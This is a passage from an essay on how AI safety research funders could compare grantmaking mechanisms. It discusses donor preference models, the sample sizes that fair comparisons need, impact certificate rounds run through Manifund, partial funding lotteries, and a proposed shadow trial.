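With these preferences, exactly one division of the money leaves no donor wanting to move her own share. It is efficient, each donor pays only for projects she values, and no group of donors can gain by lying. If the three donors care equally about their favourites and the shared project, each of the four projects gets $0.75. A donor who hides her interest in the shared project raises her favourite's funding to $1, but the shared project's funding falls to $0.67, which makes her worse off.

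Donors could also reach this division without a platform, as long as projects published what they received. If donors gave repeatedly, each responding to where the others' money had gone, their combined giving would move towards it. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) extends the results to groups whose members each propose a way to split one shared budget, which is closer to how a fund's committee works.

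These preferences might suit a funder who believes that AI safety will fail if any one of alignment, security or policy fails. But they poorly describe a funder choosing between alignment research groups, because that funder would usually want to give the most promising group more money even if a weaker one got nothing.

Most alignment funders are probably somewhere in between, with returns that fall gradually, as the S-process assumes. Brandt and colleagues also consider donors whose satisfaction is the product of their projects' funding, so that extra money for any project helps, but by less and less. These donors settle on the same division as before, which in the example gives each project $0.75 and each donor a satisfaction of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. If the favourites got $0.50 each and the shared project got $1.50, each donor's satisfaction would rise to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. But each donor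 would prefer the others to pay for the shared project, so it gets only half that amount.

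## How could anyone tell which mechanism picks better research?

Mathematics can show which funding rules reward dishonesty, but not which lead to better research. Finding that out requires comparing results, and so far most of the evidence consists of examples of success that funders chose themselves. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, credits grantmakers like Coefficient with a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise exist. He may be right, but Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also point to successes.

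### Why lists of successes mislead

Funders that make more grants have more successes to list. If 2 percent of all grants lead to a great success, a funder that makes 200 grants has a 98 percent chance of at least one, while a funder that makes 20 has a 33 percent chance, even if both choose equally well. A funder that picks examples afterwards can also pick a different measure of success for each, such as money raised for one project and number of users for another.

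Different mechanisms also attract different applicants. In 2023 Manifund and the blog Astral Codex Ten tried a new mechanism on a small set of forecasting projects. Manifund thought these projects were not quite as good as those in the blog's earlier, ordinary grants round. But the new round also had less money and a narrower topic, so Manifund couldn't tell whether the mechanism caused the difference. Comparing Manifund's small regrants with SFF's much larger grants would have the same problem to a greater degree.

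Several funders can also claim the same success, as with Timaeus and Joseph Bloom's research. Neel Nanda gave $8,000 to start a review of the AI safety research published in 2024. According to Manifund, a forum post mentioning the project then led Coefficient to pay for the rest. The review might not have started without Nanda or reached its full size without Coefficient, so each could reasonably claim most of the credit.

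### How many grants a fair comparison needs

Suppose 2 percent of the grants made through one mechanism lead to a great success, and 4 percent of those made through another. The second is twice as good, which is a huge difference. A standard test needs this many grants from each mechanism to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

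The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants by mid-2026, less than a third of the number needed. The Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 in total. According to Manifund, Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, and at that pace it would need about six years to make enough.

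With 331 grants from each mechanism, the test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. With 100 from each, the worse mechanism would have at least as many great successes as the better one 27 percent of the time.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that everyone can recognise a great success and that all great successes are equally valuable. When outcomes are heavy-tailed, one success may be worth more than all the others combined, and the ranking of mechanisms depends on which one happened to fund it.

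A graded measure, such as a quality rating for every project, needs far fewer grants. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024) works through a hypothetical trial in British health research that compares a committee with a lottery. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 132 funded projects in each group. If 20 percent of applications are funded, that takes 1,320 applications. A large funder with 180 suitable applications a year would need 7.3 years to award the grants, and would see the benefit to patients in about year 17 at the earliest. Alignment research doesn't have to wait for medical regulators, so its results should come sooner. But a rating measures what donors care about less directly than a count of great successes does.

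### What to measure

The funding a project later raises is easy to count and known early, but it mostly shows what other funders think. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and they read each other's reasons. A grantmaker could look very successful by choosing projects that she knows a larger funder is about to support. As the Timaeus calculation showed, money raised is a cost that may or may not buy good research.

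Citations at least come from researchers, but they favour popular topics and miss much of the alignment work that appears only in forum posts. Groups of authors can also raise their counts by citing each other.

Adoption by AI companies is better evidence, since most safety techniques help only if developers use them. But companies have little reason to adopt research that criticises them, and they can't yet use theory meant for future systems. The person who funds research may also be the one who uses it. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, gave $100,000 to Forethought through Manifund and wrote that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own. That is a good reason for his grant, but treating his use of the work as evidence that the grant succeeded would count his opinion twice.

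Outsiders could instead rate finished work without knowing who paid for it. This prevents loyalty to a funder from affecting the ratings, though reviewers in a small field will often recognise the authors. The reviewers may also all favour the same fashionable ideas. Consistent ratings also require many reviewers. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* describes a trial in which grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of the scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

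Forecasters could predict today what such reviewers will conclude in five years. Their predictions would arrive quickly and could cover rejected proposals too, but scoring them against the reviewers' conclusions would reward anyone who correctly guessed the reviewers' prejudices. Forecasters may also read too much into early signs. Astral Codex Ten describes a study by David Rhys-Bernard of 25,000 forecasts about seven randomised experiments, in which forecasters strongly overestimated how closely short-run results tracked long-run ones. A promising first year may therefore be weaker evidence about a project's fifth year than people expect.

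AI models can assess every project for very little money, but hindsight can distort their ratings of past proposals. A model that rates a proposal from 2023 may have been trained on text describing the project's outcome, so it can appear to predict well when it is only recalling that outcome. The funder could avoid this by saving the model's ratings before the work begins. Applicants who know which model will read their proposals can also tailor them to it.

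These measures are all flawed in different ways, so a funder who can choose among them afterwards will usually find one that makes its own grants look good. Stafford and colleagues consider it essential to choose the main measure in advance.

### Paying after the work is done

Retroactive funding is meant to avoid predictions by paying for good results once they exist. Researchers need money before then, so someone has to take on the risk. At the start, a researcher can raise money by selling investors impact certificates, which are shares in whatever the project later earns.

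In Manifund's example of an essay contest, Alice sells 20 percent of her possible winnings to Bob for $1,000, then wins a $25,000 prize. Bob gets $5,000 and Alice keeps $20,000. If she had won nothing, Bob would have lost his $1,000.

In principle this rewards investors for spotting good projects that others have missed, and for paying early. Over time, their profits would show who chooses well, which is information donors lack about grantmakers. But profits are only as accurate a measure of research quality as the final buyer's judgment.

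The contest in the example was Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 for essays on AI risk and received 135 submissions. Manifund offered to buy 5 percent of any serious entry for $50, but only five essays ended up with certificates, and none of them won. Manifund rated the experiment 2 out of 10. It had approached the contest's organiser too late to arrange an official partnership. The authors had also already done the work, so investors' money could not help them write better essays, and those who expected to win had little reason to sell.

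The table shows the prize rounds that Manifund lists as run through its impact market, apart from EA Community Choice, the quadratic funding round.

| Round | Prize money | Projects listed | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | 12 | 5 certificates, no winners |
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $31,000 | 29 | 18 projects funded, 3 profitable for investors |
| ChinaTalk essays, 2023–24 | $6,000 | 9 | not known |
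| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | about $30,000 | 25 | not known |
| ACX Grants 2024 | over $300,000 planned, partly as ordinary grants | 86 | some projects reached their funding goals |

The forecasting round is the best documented. Investors put in $33,220, and five judges valued the results at $21,125. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to about $31,000. The best investment was $300 for a student course on rationality and effective altruism, which the judges valued at $7,500. The worst mismatch was $8,000 for subsidising prediction markets, which the judges had not really wanted. Astral Codex Ten gave the round 4 out of 10, partly because investors had chosen so differently from the judges. A commenter there was kinder, calculating that outside investors had put in only about $26,000, excluding the shares that founders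 kept.

The 2024 round came closest to funding alignment research. Munn (2024), in *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*, invited investment in more than 50 proposals, some on AI alignment. The proposals that reached their funding goals included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. Nobody seems to have published what the final buyers paid.

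Manifund thought the hardest part was finding those buyers, because most donors focus on what their money could do next and see little reason to pay for existing work. In one exception, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize alongside the AI Worldviews results, for a tournament on existential risk that Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded. But nobody had promised the prize beforehand, so it can't have encouraged the tournament.

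### Why results still need a judge

A finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal, but someone still has to judge it. In the forecasting round, one judge valued an impact market for Indian journalism at $50,000, more than twice as much as the other four assigned to all 18 projects together. The organisers used the median of the five values, $1,000; the average would have been at least $10,000. Grant committees face the same choice between one enthusiast and the rest of the group. The project was also unfinished, so the judges were still partly predicting its results. Astral Codex Ten offered to reassess it later and pay up to $10,000.

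Astral Codex Ten explained the 2024 round with the example of a campaign for an animal welfare law. Once the law passes, an animal charity pays $75,000 for the certificates, and it knows what the law is worth because it regularly funds such campaigns. Alignment has no buyer who can judge value so easily, since experts disagree about finished research as well as proposals.

Investors also need to trust that the buyer will still exist when they want to sell. The five possible buyers in 2024 included the Long-Term Future Fund, which announced its closure two years later. An investor who had planned to sell it a certificate after five years would have lost that buyer.

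Certificates can also overvalue projects that could do harm, because a certificate's price can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of producing $100,000 of benefit and a 20 percent chance of doing $200,000 of harm. On average it does $20,000 of net harm, but investors would value its certificates at up to $20,000, because they share in the success and pay nothing for the damage. A buyer could refuse to reward projects that were too risky at the start, even if they turned out well, but would then have to judge the original proposals after all.

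### What lotteries among applicants have taught other fields

Several research funders now use partial lotteries. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a random draw decides among the rest, or only among the borderline cases. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) makes a theoretical case for such draws. When good proposals outnumber grants, applicants waste effort trying to outdo each other, but in a lottery they only need to be good enough to enter.

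A lottery also creates a fair comparison, because winners and losers differ only by luck and the gap between their later results shows what the money achieved. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013, which made the first such study possible. The study followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. According to HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, those who won funding published 0.95 times as many papers as those who lost, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.39, so the study can't rule out a large benefit or a large loss. One of the researchers who ran it wrote on the blog Median Watch that the study was smaller than they had hoped and that repeat applications had complicated it.

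Other funders have mostly studied who applies and who wins. After the British Academy introduced a lottery for small grants in 2022, applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) explains that the trial will continue until 2028 because three years were too short to judge the research.

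Britain's Natural Environment Research Council compared about 605 applications from before it introduced a lottery with about 605 from after. Success rates differed less by sex, ethnicity and disability in the second group, but NERC (2025) could not distinguish the change from chance. The council had changed other parts of the process at the same time, and chance in that lottery draw had narrowed the gaps. The UK Metascience Unit concludes that there isn't enough evidence to call partial lotteries highly effective.

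The details of the draw also matter. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which two borderline proposals each have a 50 percent chance of a grant. If one reviewer raises a third proposal's score by one point, it enters the draw, and all three now have a 33 percent chance. In the paper's tests on real reviews, changing one score by a point could move an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. The paper proposes a draw in which the chance rises in a straight line with the score, from 0 for weak proposals to 100 percent for strong ones. With two grants for four proposals, the chances might be 0, 20, 80 and 100 percent.

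Drawing lots among all proposals above a minimum standard, as the British Academy does, has a different weakness. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a proposal can then lose to one that is clearly worse. The Swiss National Science Foundation's method mostly avoids this by estimating how uncertain each proposal's rank is. Only proposals whose range of plausible ranks includes the funding cut-off enter the draw (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, 2021).

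### Ranking the same work by different rules

Researchers can also compare selection rules without giving anyone money, if they know what happened to the work that reviewers rejected. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) used 10,625 papers rejected by the machine learning conference ICLR to test which rule would have found the most-cited papers if the conference had accepted 10 percent more. The table compares each rule with a random draw from the rejected papers, on a scale where 100 is the most cited paper of its year.

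| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far above the others | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" that can rescue one proposal the rest of the panel would reject. The last row tests the idea that a lone enthusiast can spot good work the others miss, and the enthusiast's judgment was no better than chance. Picking papers by their highest single score worked well only because papers with one very high score tend to have a high average too. This is the best evidence so far against relying on a single supporter, as regranting does and the S-process often does.

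This evidence is still far from conclusive. Wang measured average citations, while the argument for lone enthusiasts is that they find rare great successes. Wang also couldn't verify a citation record for about 30 percent of the papers. ICLR's reviewers weren't each choosing one paper to rescue. And a regrantor who spends a tenth of her budget on someone she has worked with may know much more than a reviewer who gives a high score.

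### A trial that alignment funders could run

Funders could combine these methods. Suppose 300 applicants agree to take part, and two mechanisms, such as an S-process panel and a committee that averages scores, each choose 100 of them without seeing the other's choices. Stafford and colleagues call this a shadow experiment, because the funder can record what another method would have chosen without acting on it. If both mechanisms choose 60 of the same applications, each has also chosen 40 that the other rejected.

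The funder would pay for the 60 projects that both mechanisms chose and reject the 160 that neither did. These projects can't show which mechanism is better because the two agreed on them. The other 80, which only one mechanism chose, are the borderline cases. After removing any that might do harm, the funder would fund half of them at random, 20 from each mechanism's list. Comparing the two groups of 20 shows which mechanism made better choices where they disagreed. Comparing the 40 funded projects with the 40 unfunded ones shows what the money achieved. The funder could also give stronger proposals a better chance of funding, as Goldberg and colleagues suggest, if it records each proposal's chance and adjusts for it in the analysis.

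One round would be too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need about 98 funded projects from each list if reviewers could measure quality perfectly. Imperfect ratings raise the number:

projects needed = 98 / reliability of the ratings

If alignment reviewers were as consistent as those in the UK trial, using three reviewers per project would require 245 projects from each list, which would take more than 12 rounds. Using nine would require 140 from each list, or seven rounds. Rating the 280 disputed grants from those seven rounds would cost about $500,000 if each reviewer spent two hours on a project and earned $100 an hour. That is less than 2 percent of the value of those grants if they averaged $100,000, although rating the unfunded applicants' work as well would double the cost.

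Before each draw, evaluators would record a sealed estimate of each project's chance of later being rated in the top tenth. The organisers could then score every prediction about a project they rate, including the 60 that both mechanisms chose. If a project reached the top tenth, an evaluator who had given it a 60 percent chance would have a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and one who had given it 10 percent would have an error of 0.81. Sealing the predictions would also keep evaluators from misremembering how much they had favoured the successful projects.

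| Review | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| After one year | Whether funded teams did the work, and whether unfunded teams found money elsewhere |
| After three years | How nine reviewers rate each project's results without knowing who chose it; this is the main measure |
| After five years | Whether other researchers and AI developers still use the results |

Getting people to report back may be hard. When Astral Codex Ten collected one- and three-year updates for *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, many grantees did not reply, partly because the requests went to their spam folders. The trial's organisers could hold back a small final payment until a team reports, and pay unfunded applicants for their time. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, could help show who found other funding. Many unfunded applicants probably would find it because there is so much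 new money in the field, and this would make it harder to see what the trial's own grants achieved.

The organisers should also publish their plan at the start and promise to publish the results whatever they are. After the New Zealand study found no clear effect, journal reviewers asked for four different changes to the data behind its main measure. Funders with a favourite mechanism would be tempted to ask for similar changes.

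A shared pool of applications tests how well people choose, but some mechanisms may work mainly by finding projects that would never have applied. The organisers should therefore let each mechanism add candidates to the pool and record who found them. Quadratic funding would be harder to include because donors may behave differently with imaginary money, so the organisers would have to give them real credits to spend.

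Coefficient already helps pay for this kind of research in other fields. It and UKRI, the British government's research funding agency, finance a programme of studies on how to fund and organise science (UKRI, *Metascience research grants*).
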